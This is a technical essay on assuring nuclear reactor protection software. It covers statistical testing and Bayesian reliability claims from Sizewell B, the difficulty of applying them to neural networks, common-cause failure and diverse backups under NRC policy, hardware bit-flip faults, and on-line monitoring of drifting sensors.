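Critics concentrated on the backup. *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (The Independent, July 1992) reported that members of the government's advisory committee on nuclear safety feared the backup did not cover all possible faults. NII had asked Nuclear Electric to consider extending it as a "prudent" measure, but the company denied that it was inadequate in any way. Six months later, the British Computer Society, a professional body, suggested in an open letter that Nuclear Electric upgrade the backup. Wilkie's *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (1993) reported that the society thought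 it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines, and saw gaps in the demonstration that the program matched its specification. Nuclear Electric's control and instrumentation manager replied that the overall safety case did not depend on perfect software.

That reply is correct, because a target of one in 1,000 allows for some faults, provided that real demands rarely trigger them. But the reply does not show how anyone could know that demands will trigger them rarely enough.

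### Reviewing the code

NII believed that no analysis could predict that software would meet a numerical target, and that no form of dynamic testing, in which engineers run the program and watch what it does, was well enough proven to show that it did. It therefore used a "special case procedure", meant for equipment whose technology rules out the usual justification. Nuclear Electric had to show, among other things, that the specification was correct, that the developers had followed international standards, that people independent of them had verified the work, and that a further independent team had examined the finished product.

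Westinghouse, the supplier, wrote most of the code in a language called PL/M-86, under rules meant to keep it readable. Nuclear Electric then spent about as much effort assessing the software as Westinghouse had spent developing it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) covers one part of the assessment. The analysts used a tool called MALPAS, which works out mathematically what a piece of code does to its inputs, so that someone can compare the result with the specification. Littlewood and colleagues note that such tools handle only a limited subset of a programming language, and that translating other code into that subset is slow and can introduce errors.

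The engineers then stored the program in read-only chips. Operators could change calibrations but could not add code, according to a 1993 interview reprinted in Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015).

A review of this kind finds faults and gives good reasons to trust the system, but nobody has a reliable way to convert a list of corrected discrepancies into a probability of failure, such as one in 1,000 demands. Testing can provide an estimate of that probability, at least in principle.

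### The number of failure-free tests

*Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a programme planned for the second half of 1992. The tests used a representative set of the equipment and a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates, and took about five minutes each on average. *Optimising the Reliability that can be Claimed for a Software-based System* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) notes that the engineers tested only one of the four channels. For finding software faults, this was as good as testing all four, because every channel contained the same program and therefore the same faults.

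Suppose the system fails on a fraction p of demands. It passes one randomly chosen test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim that the true failure probability is below p, the tests must be numerous enough that a system as bad as p would probably have failed at least one of them. If C is the required confidence, the chance that such a system passes everything must be no more than 1 − C:

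(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − p) is negative, gives the smallest sufficient number:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For small p and 99% confidence, the number of failure-free tests needed is about 4.6/p. The following table shows how long they would take at five minutes per test, with one harness running day and night.

| Claimed failure probability | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence | Time |
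|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 16 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 160 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,515 | 4.4 years |

Here, "99% confidence" means that a system with a failure probability of one in 1,000 or worse would fail the test series at least 99 times out of 100. It does not mean that this system has a 99% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how plausible that was before the tests.

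In a talk for EDF Energy, which now runs Sizewell B, Kuball (2024) listed the main conditions the tests must meet for the formula to apply.

The tests must be independent, so that no result depends on an earlier one. For a protection system, one test is therefore one whole event. A simulated pipe break may last ten minutes and supply 600 successive sets of readings, but these count as one test because they resemble each other closely. Counting them as 600 tests would make the claimed failure probability hundreds of times too low.

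Engineers must also draw the tests at random from the operational profile, which is the range of demands the system will meet in service and how often each kind occurs. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, stress that the simulated events must occur in the right proportions as well as be physically possible.

A person or program has to recognise every wrong response. If a checking program is built on the same misunderstanding as the software, it will count the resulting failures as passes.

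Finally, the system must not change. If a test reveals a fault and the programmers correct it, the result is a new, untested program. They could instead leave the fault in and run more tests, since a single failure in about 6,600 tests still supports the claim of one in 1,000. But few regulators would be happy to license a protection system with a known fault of that kind.

### The dispute over what the tests proved

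By the end of the assessment, NII and the other assessors agreed that the primary system was reliable enough for its target of one in 1,000. They based this on the quality of the development, the analysis of the code and the dynamic tests together. Littlewood and colleagues recount that others thought Nuclear Electric should also have tested the system on a statistically representative set of simulated demands and calculated the failure probability directly from the results. Bishop and Povyakalo call the Sizewell B tests statistical, so the disagreement was about whether the tests matched real demands closely enough for the formula to apply.

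The critics wanted more confidence in the same claim, not a stronger claim. The study group found no objective principle for deciding whether that extra confidence was necessary, and it recommended that regulators define what makes a safety case "adequate". It also concluded that a safety case should include a measurement of software reliability as one source of evidence, which is close to the critics' position.

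Sizewell B started up in 1995 with its hardwired backup. Practice has since moved in the critics' direction. The safety report for Hinkley Point C, the next British plant, includes statistical testing in its approach to software, according to EDF Energy (2012). In March 2024, inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (2024) visited Framatome's facility in Germany, where the plant's protection system was being tested, and noted that testing plays a significant role in the safety justification. Code review has also continued. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020) reported that the engineering company Atkins would apply MALPAS to Hinkley Point C in what would be the largest formal proof completed with the tool to date.

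### Where testing runs out

Two papers from 1993 explain why this approach cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates that some industries want. Butler and Finelli of NASA wrote *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* about systems such as aircraft controls. Aviation's target for design errors is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. By the same reasoning as before, 99% confidence in that figure takes 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or about 525,000 years on one computer. A thousand computers in parallel would still need more than five centuries. Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the declining rate at which testers find faults, and concluded that these models still require excessive testing.

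*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how far a failure-free record can predict future success. It considers an assessor who knows nothing about the failure probability and so treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n successful demands, this assessor should put the chance of another n successes at (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is about one half. Five thousand successes thus give roughly even odds of five thousand more. Anyone who expects a million successes in a row must base that expectation mostly on something other than the tests.

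Neither argument shows that very reliable software is impossible. Airliners have flown for years on software that has not failed, but a regulator has to decide before such a record exists. A reactor protection system is also a much easier case than an aircraft's controls, because it rarely has to act and its target failure rate is at least a thousand times higher than the rates at which testing becomes infeasible. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case, and that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

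### Counting other evidence

The formula does not account for the code review, but Bayesian methods can. Before the tests, the assessor expresses a belief about p as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then updates it with the results. But a complete distribution contains far more detail than anyone really believes, and two priors that fit the assessor's opinion equally well can give very different answers.

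Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and colleagues proposed a way round this in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial belief. The calculation then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least favourable result.

For example, suppose that the code review persuades an assessor, with probability θ, that the failure probability is no worse than ε = 10⁻⁴. The plant needs to show that it is no worse than p = 10⁻³. Failure-free tests favour low values, so the least favourable prior puts all of θ at exactly 10⁻⁴, the worst value in the good range, and the remaining 1 − θ just above 10⁻³, the best value in the bad range. After n failure-free tests, the probability that the system meets its target is

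θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this equal to 99% gives the number of tests.

| Prior belief that p is at most 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free tests to be 99% sure of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2,663 |
| 50% | 5,103 |
| 10% | 7,543 |

A good review greatly reduces the testing needed. An assessor who starts with even odds that the system is good enough needs more than the 4,603 tests given by the standard formula, partly because the 99% here is the probability that this system is good enough, which is a stronger claim than the formula's 99%.

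The assessor's prior confidence must also be in a failure rate lower than the target. Suppose the target is 10⁻³, and the assessor is 90% sure that p is at most 10⁻³ but will not commit to anything more. The least favourable prior then puts 90% of the belief at exactly 10⁻³ and 10% just above it. No test can distinguish those two values, so the assessor is still 90% sure after a million successes.

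### The same calculation for a deep network

Neither formula depends on what is inside the system, so 4,603 successes in random testing are the same evidence about the failure rate whether the system contains one comparison or a billion weights. A network with fixed weights has a failure probability just as a program does, which is the share of real demands it gets wrong. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC argue that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems, because their complexity multiplies the number of internal states. That is a good argument against trying to test every state, but it does not apply to random testing.

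The number of tests is also manageable. An assessor with very little faith in how developers build networks might start from the bottom row of the table, which requires 7,543 tests, but these would take only 26 days on the Sizewell B harness. A network usually computes its output in a fraction of a second, so the plant simulation would determine how long each test takes, and engineers can run many simulations at once. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* describes similar hopes of running conventional software on simulated hardware in massively parallel tests.

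The assumptions are much harder to satisfy for a network, especially the one about the mix of demands. Littlewood and colleagues considered the possible demands on a reactor safety system, and their frequencies, to be well understood. This is plausible for broad kinds of event, such as pump failures and pipe breaks, whose frequencies safety analysts already estimate. It may also be enough for a pressure trip, which depends only on whether one number crosses a limit. A network with 20 inputs responds to the whole pattern, including sensor noise, slow drift and the effects of any valve being out of service. The mix of test demands would have to match real demands at that level of detail, and no plant has had enough accidents to show what that mix should be.

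If the mix of tests differs from the mix of real demands, the true failure probability can be much higher than the tests suggest. Suppose engineers run 4,603 failure-free tests, of which 1%, or 46, represent a certain kind of leak. For that leak alone, 46 successes show only that the network fails less than about 10% of the time. If such leaks make up 20% of real demands, the overall failure probability could be nearly 2%, which is 19 times the target. If no kind of demand is more than k times as common in reality as in the tests, the true failure probability is at most k times the one that the tests support, but nobody knows k for accidents that have never happened.

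Developers can remove part of the problem by testing each kind of event separately, because the claim for each kind then holds whatever their proportions. With 20 kinds and 4,603 tests of each, this takes 92,060 tests. But variation within each kind remains a problem, and there may be kinds that nobody listed. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed because it reused Ariane 4 software in launch conditions the software wasn't designed for.

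### The simulator and the cost of retraining

Sizewell B's tests depended on simulated events too, but the specification defined the correct response. If the simulated pressure passed the set point, the system had to trip the reactor, even if the simulator made the pressure rise slightly too fast. A network that diagnoses accidents has no such rule, so the simulator usually supplies both the readings and the correct diagnosis. It has usually produced the training data as well. The network then learns the simulator's mistakes, which are scored as correct in the test.

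The simulator's accuracy limits how low a failure probability the tests can demonstrate. If the simulator is wrong in a way that matters for one event in 100, the tests cannot rule out a failure probability of one in 100 in the real plant, however many the network passes. More runs reduce the statistical uncertainty but not the simulator's error. Only evidence from outside the simulator can reduce that error, such as experiments, records of real events, or a second simulator with different physics models.

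Retraining is the other difficulty, because a retrained network counts as a new system and testing must start again. Littlewood and colleagues applied the rule about unchanged software even to the calibrations that operators at Sizewell B could change. They regarded recalibration data as "just another form of software", because a changed number can alter behaviour as much as a changed line of code. The same reasoning applies to a network's weights, which are also numbers. The study group also mentions the Canadian plant at Darlington, where the operator could not get approval for any change to the protection software after commissioning, because showing that a change was harmless was judged infeasible. That restriction was burdensome for a conventional program, and it would be more so for a network, which many developers expect to retrain every time the plant changes its fuel or its sensors.

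Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence from a successful one. A network that just misses the target has a 1% chance of passing all 4,603 tests. If developers produce 100 such networks and test each on a fresh set of events, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. Reusing the same events would be worse, because the developers would gradually fit the network to the test. An assessor therefore needs to know how many versions failed before the one in the safety case passed.

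### Whether "no method exists"

Statistical testing can quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and several researchers have adapted it to neural networks. The regulators' statement of September 2024 that no method exists to do this is therefore too strong if taken literally.

In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Xingyu Zhao, Xiaowei Huang and colleagues applied conservative Bayesian inference, using verification of the network as a source of prior belief and operational data as the tests. Their *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (2021) uses the network's behaviour around each test point. It divides the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should get the same answer. For each cell i, the assessor estimates the probability qᵢ that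 a real input falls there and the fraction λᵢ of the cell on which the network is wrong. The probability of an error on a random input is the sum of qᵢλᵢ over all the cells.

This method needs fewer labels than ordinary testing because one labelled example covers a whole cell. An assessor can search the cell for errors without working out the right answer for each input. This suits networks, whose errors often lie very close to inputs they handle correctly. But the assessor also needs the values of qᵢ, which are the operational profile in much finer detail. Developers can estimate these from recordings for a camera on a vehicle, but for a reactor accident they would have to get them from a simulator, along with the right answers. There would also be far too many cells to examine one by one, so the assessor has to examine a sample and extrapolate to the rest.

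Doubt about assumptions like these limits how much confidence testing can justify. If an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the test mix or the simulator is badly wrong, then in the worst case no number of successful tests should raise confidence in the target above 95%. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that the intensive and expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong.

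The regulators are therefore right about the case that matters most to them, a network that has to recognise rare accidents. An assessor can calculate a failure probability for such a network but cannot yet show that it applies to the real plant. A failure rate is easier to establish for a network that reads weld images, because engineers can collect several thousand real images, find the right answers by cutting the welds open or inspecting them in another way, and count the errors. A network that trips the reactor may face one real demand a year, and replacing its simulated tests with real ones would then take 4,603 years.

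## Common-cause failure: backing up a network with copies or with something different

A plant that cannot show that a single network is reliable enough might install several, since a vote among four channels can make up for the failure of one. This works well against faults that affect one channel at a time, but it gives no protection against common-cause failures. In a common-cause failure, several channels fail together for the same reason, such as a flood or a mistake in a program that every channel runs.

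### What a shared fault does to the vote

Take four channels, any two of which can trip the reactor. The system fails when three or four of them miss the same demand. If each channel fails on a fraction p of demands, independently of the others, the probability of this is

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

The first term covers the four ways in which exactly three channels can fail, and the second covers the failure of all four. If each channel fails one time in a hundred, the system fails about four times in a million (3.97 × 10⁻⁶), which makes it about 2,500 times less likely to fail than a single channel.

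Now suppose that 5% of a channel's failures have a cause that disables all four channels at once. Reliability engineers call this fraction β. The probability of a shared failure is then βp = 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, more than 100 times the previous total.

| Share of failures common to all four channels | System failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| 1% | 104 |
| 5% | 503 |
| 50% | 5,000 |
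| All | 10,000 |

The shared part becomes larger than the independent part once it exceeds 0.04% of failures, or one in 2,500. Adding a fifth or sixth channel does not reduce the shared part.

Four copies of a network have the same weights, so they compute the same function. Each copy has its own sensors, but these measure the same coolant, so their readings differ only by measurement error. If one copy misclassifies a leak as normal operation, the other three receive nearly the same readings and make the same error. Their outputs differ only when the readings are so close to the network's decision boundary that sensor noise puts them on different sides of it. For network errors, β is therefore close to 100%, and four channels are hardly better than one. Failures of chips and power supplies remain mostly independent. If network errors cause half of a channel's failures and hardware causes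 the other half, the system fails about 5,000 times per million demands.

Copies also weaken the protection against spurious trips. If each channel raises a false alarm one time in a hundred, two or more of four independent channels raise one at the same time about six times in ten thousand. Four copies of a network nearly always agree, so almost every false alarm becomes a trip.

### What an American applicant must show

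In 1969, before protection systems had computers, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for common-cause failures. General Design Criterion 22, a federal rule for plant design, requires designers to use diversity "to the extent practical" so that redundant channels do not all lose the protection function together.

Digital equipment made the problem harder because every channel could now contain the same hidden mistake. In April 1993 the NRC's staff proposed a policy in SECY-93-087, and in July the Commission, which heads the agency, adopted a modified version. Its first two points, quoted in NRC slides, required applicants to assess a plant's defence in depth and diversity, and to analyse each postulated common failure for every event in the safety analysis. If a common failure could disable a safety function, applicants had to provide a different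 means of protection. The Commission classed these failures as "beyond design-basis", meaning possible but too unlikely to consider fully in the design, so applicants could analyse them with realistic assumptions instead of worst-case ones.

In August 2022 the agency's executive director for operations, Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, asked the Commission to accept arguments based on risk as well, including arguments for having no diverse automatic system at all. NRC staff described this as a second path beside the existing one. The Commission approved it with edits in May 2023, in a decision numbered SRM-SECY-22-0076. The text is in the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), better known as Branch Technical Position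 7-19, explains how reviewers should apply it. An applicant has to do four things:

1. Assess the whole plant, with the new digital system in it, for vulnerability to common-cause failure. The depth of the assessment depends on how much the system matters to risk.
2. Analyse each postulated common-cause failure, with realistic assumptions, a risk-informed approach or both.
3. Show that the plant can reasonably prevent or mitigate each failure, or that the failure is not significant to risk. If the applicant cannot show this for a significant failure by other means, the plant must have a diverse means of protection.
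4. Provide displays and manual controls in the main control room that are unlikely to fail for the same reason as the digital system, or propose something equally safe.

A reactor trip system always needs the detailed version of this assessment. A control room chiller is also safety-related but needs a much less detailed one, because operators have other ways to cope if it fails.

The NRC lists identical copies of software among the conditions that can make redundant channels vulnerable to common-cause failure, and four copies of the same network meet that condition. An applicant can remove such a failure from further consideration through diversity within the system, testing or other justified measures. Testing is unpromising for a deep network because the NRC considers only relatively simple digital designs fully testable. The risk-informed path is also difficult because it requires an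 estimate of how often the network will fail in real accidents. For a network that trips the reactor, the remaining option is usually a diverse backup.

A diverse means may perform the same function as the digital system or a different one. It may be automatic, or manual if operators have enough time to act. It does not have to be safety-related equipment if its quality is good enough for the job. The applicant must document why it is unlikely to suffer the same common-cause failure as the digital system.

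The NRC may be about to change the rules around this policy. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) described a proposed 553-page package as possibly the agency's most consequential reactor licensing reform in a generation. It is unclear whether the package would alter the policy on common-cause failure. Neither the policy nor Branch Technical Position 7-19 is a regulation, so new licensing rules could leave both unchanged. A change to General Design Criterion 22 would matter more, because it is the regulation that calls for diversity in protection systems.

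### Whether separately built versions fail separately

An applicant might offer a second network, built by another team or trained differently, as the diverse means. This argument depends on the two networks failing on different inputs.

Software engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from one specification, and the system uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a test of that hope. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random tests and compared the outputs with those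 of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently, and on two tests eight failed at once. The common faults involved programs from both universities, so contact between students does not explain them. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the experiment. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people make mistakes in the same places.

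The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson had originally concluded that an N-version system may be less reliable than it would be if its versions failed independently, not that the method never works.

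A recent repeat supports both halves of that conclusion. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding tools and tested the 48 programs that passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. Voting removed the failures that only one program in a trio had and left those that at least two shared. Many of these shared failures came from the same geometry mistake, which appeared in programs in all three programming languages.

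Ron and colleagues trace the theory behind such results to Eckhardt and Lee. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly built version gets input x wrong. Two versions built separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over inputs and Var the variance. The first term is the prediction from independence. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

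A small share of hard inputs is enough to make voting much less effective. Suppose four separately trained networks each fail on 1% of demands, and all the failures fall within the hardest 2%, where each network has an even chance of being wrong. On a hard demand, at least three of the four fail with probability 5/16, so the system fails on 0.02 × 5/16, or about 0.6%, of all demands. If the networks failed independently, the system would fail on about four demands in a million. Four copies of one network would fail on 1% of demands, so developing four separate networks cuts the failure rate by less than half.

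### Shared errors between networks

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compared two ways to add diversity to a network that finds objects in images from a driving simulator. One ran the same network on up to five cameras, much as a plant might run copies of a network on separate sensors. The other ran up to five different networks on a single camera. One network on one camera was wrong on 19.4% of objects. With five cameras, all the outputs were wrong together on 9.7% of objects, and with five different networks, on 4.4%.

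Different networks were therefore the better choice, but their errors were far from independent. If five networks each erred independently at the first one's error rate, all five would be wrong on about 0.03% of objects. The type of network also mattered, since pairs from one family of designs erred together on about 15% of objects, while the best mixed pair did so on 7%.

Even a completely different method may not help if it reads the same data. Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Architectures, One Error*, trained ten classifiers to identify land cover from the spectrum of light in an aerial image. Seven were neural networks of various kinds, and three were older statistical methods. On one training run, all ten misclassified 1,779 of 39,191 test pixels. If each had erred independently on as many as 30% of the pixels, the expected number of shared errors would be less than one.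 Most of these errors persisted after retraining, with all ten methods misclassifying 1,156 of the same pixels on every one of five runs. Most of the errors confused two classes. Faghih and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the spectra, and a better algorithm cannot recover information that the measurement does not contain.

People can have trouble with the same inputs as networks. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026), six experienced dermatologists examined 190 skin images that five networks tended to get wrong and 80 that all five got right. Their agreement with the correct diagnosis, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is complete agreement and 0 is no more than chance), was 0.08 on the first set and 0.61 on the second. Poor image quality was part of the reason for the low agreement on the first set. Where a plant offers manual action as its diverse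 means, an operator who has to diagnose an event from the same ambiguous readings as the network may fail on the same events.

Language models share errors as well. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

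These results weaken proposals that rely on networks making independent errors, such as the voting scheme in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025). The percentages will not apply to reactor data, but some of the causes of shared errors probably will. Two networks for the same plant would probably read the same sensors and train on the same accident simulator, so tests on simulated accidents would miss any error both had learned from the simulator. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where the required reliability is very high.

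### When the hardware corrupts the network

Copies are more useful against hardware faults. A particle of radiation or a failing memory cell can flip a stored bit, and the effect on a network depends on which bit. Computers often store a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the number's size, and 23 for its digits. If a weight is 0.5, flipping its last digit bit changes it by only 0.00000006, but flipping its highest exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

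In fault injection, researchers deliberately flip bits, in a simulation or on a real chip, and watch the output. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which flips in the high exponent bits produced disproportionately large errors, and a single flip in the most significant bits of the weights could make a network's output nearly random. A reviewer therefore learns little from the average effect of a random flip, because most flips are harmless and a few are disastrous.

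Flipping one bit at a time may also be too mild a test. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used more than three million hours of simulator time to inject faults into the logic of a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most large networks. Some faults turned a result into zero, infinity or an invalid number. Most of the faults that flipped bits in a result flipped more than one.

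*Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) counts a fault as critical if it changes the network's classification and as non-critical if it only changes a numerical value. That distinction suits a network that classifies events, but it would be unsafe for one that estimates a temperature the plant compares with a set point, because an error of a few degrees could prevent a trip.

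Tests in a proton beam have produced similar failures on a real chip. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) reports seven interruptions of the operating system and one silent fault, after which the network output the same class every time. A watchdog timer, which raises an alarm when a program stops responding, can catch an interruption but does not check whether a completed answer is correct. In a protection system, an output stuck at "normal" would look the same as the correct output during normal operation.

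The usual protection for memory is an error-correcting code. A common version adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which lets the hardware correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. *SANAI* (2026) describes conventional codes as reliable but says they use a lot of memory and energy. It proposes hiding the check bits inside the weights. Other methods limit how large the numbers inside the network can become, or retrain the network to tolerate errors, but neither restores the original weights, and a retrained network needs testing again.

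A small network in a protection system needs little memory, even with error checking. The example network's 3,651 weights take up about 15 kilobytes, and check bits would add less than two. Catching faults in the arithmetic circuits takes more resources, because a memory code does not cover them. Running every calculation twice and comparing the answers catches a temporary fault, but it doubles the computing time, for example from five milliseconds to ten, and misses a corrupted weight because both runs would use it. Feeding the network inputs from a known accident at regular intervals would reveal an output stuck at "normal", but the test signal must not trip the reactor or delay the response to a real event. Each of these measures adds hardware or code that can itself fail and that an assessor has to review.

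Voting protects against most of the remaining hardware faults, because a flipped bit in one channel leaves the other three intact. It does not protect against hardware causes that reach every channel, such as a design flaw in one model of chip or a corrupted file that engineers load into all four. Identical networks make single-channel faults easier to find. They should give nearly the same output for nearly the same readings, so a channel that drifts away from the rest probably has a fault. The outputs of different networks sometimes differ even when nothing is broken, so the same check would need a wider tolerance and would miss smaller faults.

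### A second network or a simple backup

One arrangement combines both kinds of redundancy by using four copies of a network to cover hardware faults and a different backup, such as a second network or a conventional trip with a fixed set point, to cover the network's own errors.

In the example, the network fails on 1% of demands, all of them hard ones. A second, separately trained network also fails on half of those, so the combination fails on 0.5% of demands. If the backup were instead a conventional trip that caught nine in ten of the accidents the first network misses, the combination would fail on 0.1% of demands. If the trip covered all of those accidents and failed only one time in 1,000 for unrelated reasons, the combination would fail once in 100,000 demands.

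These numbers are illustrative. The two options also need very different evidence. For the conventional trip, an engineer can assume that the network has failed completely, go through the accidents in the safety analysis one by one, and calculate whether the trip acts in time. American policy already calls for this analysis. For a second network, the applicant has to show how often both networks fail together. Showing with 99% confidence that this happens at most once in 100,000 demands takes 460,515 failure-free tests of the pair, according to the formula used for Sizewell B. These tests are open to the same doubts about the simulator and the mix of demands as tests of a single network.

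Even a simple backup needs to be checked for anything it shares with the network. If both use the same pressure sensor, a fault in that sensor can cause errors in both. The land-cover experiment is a reason to also have the backup measure a different physical quantity, since an accident that looks harmless in one set of readings may show up in another. Sizewell B used a different technology, a hardwired system, to back up its computers.

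The main weakness of a simple backup is that it may not detect every danger in time. A plant might want a network because no single reading reveals the danger, as when a fuel rod is close to overheating but pressure and power look normal. A conventional trip may then act too late. Engineers can tighten its set point, but this causes more spurious trips and may cancel the benefit of the network. The policy helps a little because it allows realistic assumptions, under which a trip that would be slightly late in a worst-case calculation can still be acceptable.

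If no simple trip covers an accident, a second network would catch some of the cases the first misses, but nobody could say how many. Disagreement between the two networks gives operators a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right, because networks often make the same mistake. If the network controls equipment continuously, its backup must also take over without disturbing the plant, which is harder than dropping the control rods.

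## Networks that check plant instruments

A faulty sensor can cause errors in a network and its backup at the same time, so plant staff work hard to keep sensors accurate. Machine learning has helped them do this since the 1990s. In on-line monitoring, a model learns from plant records how readings normally move together, estimates each reading from the others, and flags any sensor whose reading drifts from its estimate.

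Plants have traditionally checked their instruments by manual calibration. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension* describes how technicians isolate an instrument, sometimes removing it from the plant, and feed it a series of known inputs. American plants have usually done this for safety-related instruments at every refuelling outage. *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, written for the NRC by two University of Tennessee researchers in 2006, cites studies in which fewer than 5% of the 50 to 150 calibrated channels needed correction. At $900 to $2,000 per channel, a plant that calibrates 100 channels spends $90,000 to $200,000 to find perhaps five that need attention. The work also exposes technicians to radiation, and they can accidentally put a good instrument out of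 adjustment. A sensor that goes wrong just after an outage may stay in use until the next one.

### One drifting sensor

Suppose four sensors measure a coolant pressure of 15.50 megapascals, and the fourth starts to drift, reading 0.01 megapascals lower each month. Downward drift is the dangerous kind because it delays a high-pressure trip. The plant checks its sensors every three months. "On-line" means only that the data come from a running plant, so a separate computer can analyse them later.

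At each check, the model uses all the sensor readings, x, to estimate what each sensor should read, x̂. The difference, r = x − x̂, is the residual. The program smooths the residuals to remove noise and compares their size with two limits. If a residual passes the lower limit, the plant calibrates the sensor at the next outage. If it passes the upper limit, the plant must immediately treat the sensor as inoperable.

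The upper limit has to agree with the errors that engineers already allowed for when they chose the trip set point. If those errors are independent, the formula is

upper limit = √(d² + t² + c² − m² − s²)

Here d is the permitted drift, t is the error of the test equipment and c is the accuracy of calibration. The other two terms come from the monitoring itself, where m is the largest expected error in the model's estimate and s is an allowance for observing the sensor at only one operating point.

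Suppose the set-point calculation allows 0.12 megapascals of drift over an 18-month fuel cycle. The sensor can keep drifting for three months after a check, so the plant may use only 15/18 of that allowance, which makes d = 0.10. With t and c both 0.03, m = 0.05 and s = 0.02, the upper limit is 0.094. Engineers choose the lower limit by judgement, and 0.07 would be reasonable. If the model's estimate stays at 15.50, the checks go as follows.

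| Month | Reading | Residual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.47 | −0.03 | Acceptable |
| 6 | 15.44 | −0.06 | Acceptable |
| 9 | 15.41 | −0.09 | Calibrate at the next outage |
| 12 | 15.38 | −0.12 | Inoperable |

A less certain model leaves less room for drift. If the model's uncertainty, m, rises from 0.05 to 0.09, the upper limit falls to 0.057, and at 0.11 there is no room left. In an example from the NRC review, a slowly drifting sensor required action almost a year earlier with a highly uncertain model than with a more certain one.

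### How a bad sensor corrupts the estimates

The table assumes that the estimate stays at 15.50 even though the bad sensor is one of the model's inputs. With the simplest possible model, a plain average of the four sensors, the estimate shifts. By month 9 the fourth sensor reads 0.09 low, which pulls the average down by 0.0225. The sensor's residual is then only 0.0675, just inside the lower limit, so the check misses the fault. The three healthy sensors also appear to read 0.0225 too high, an effect engineers call spillover.

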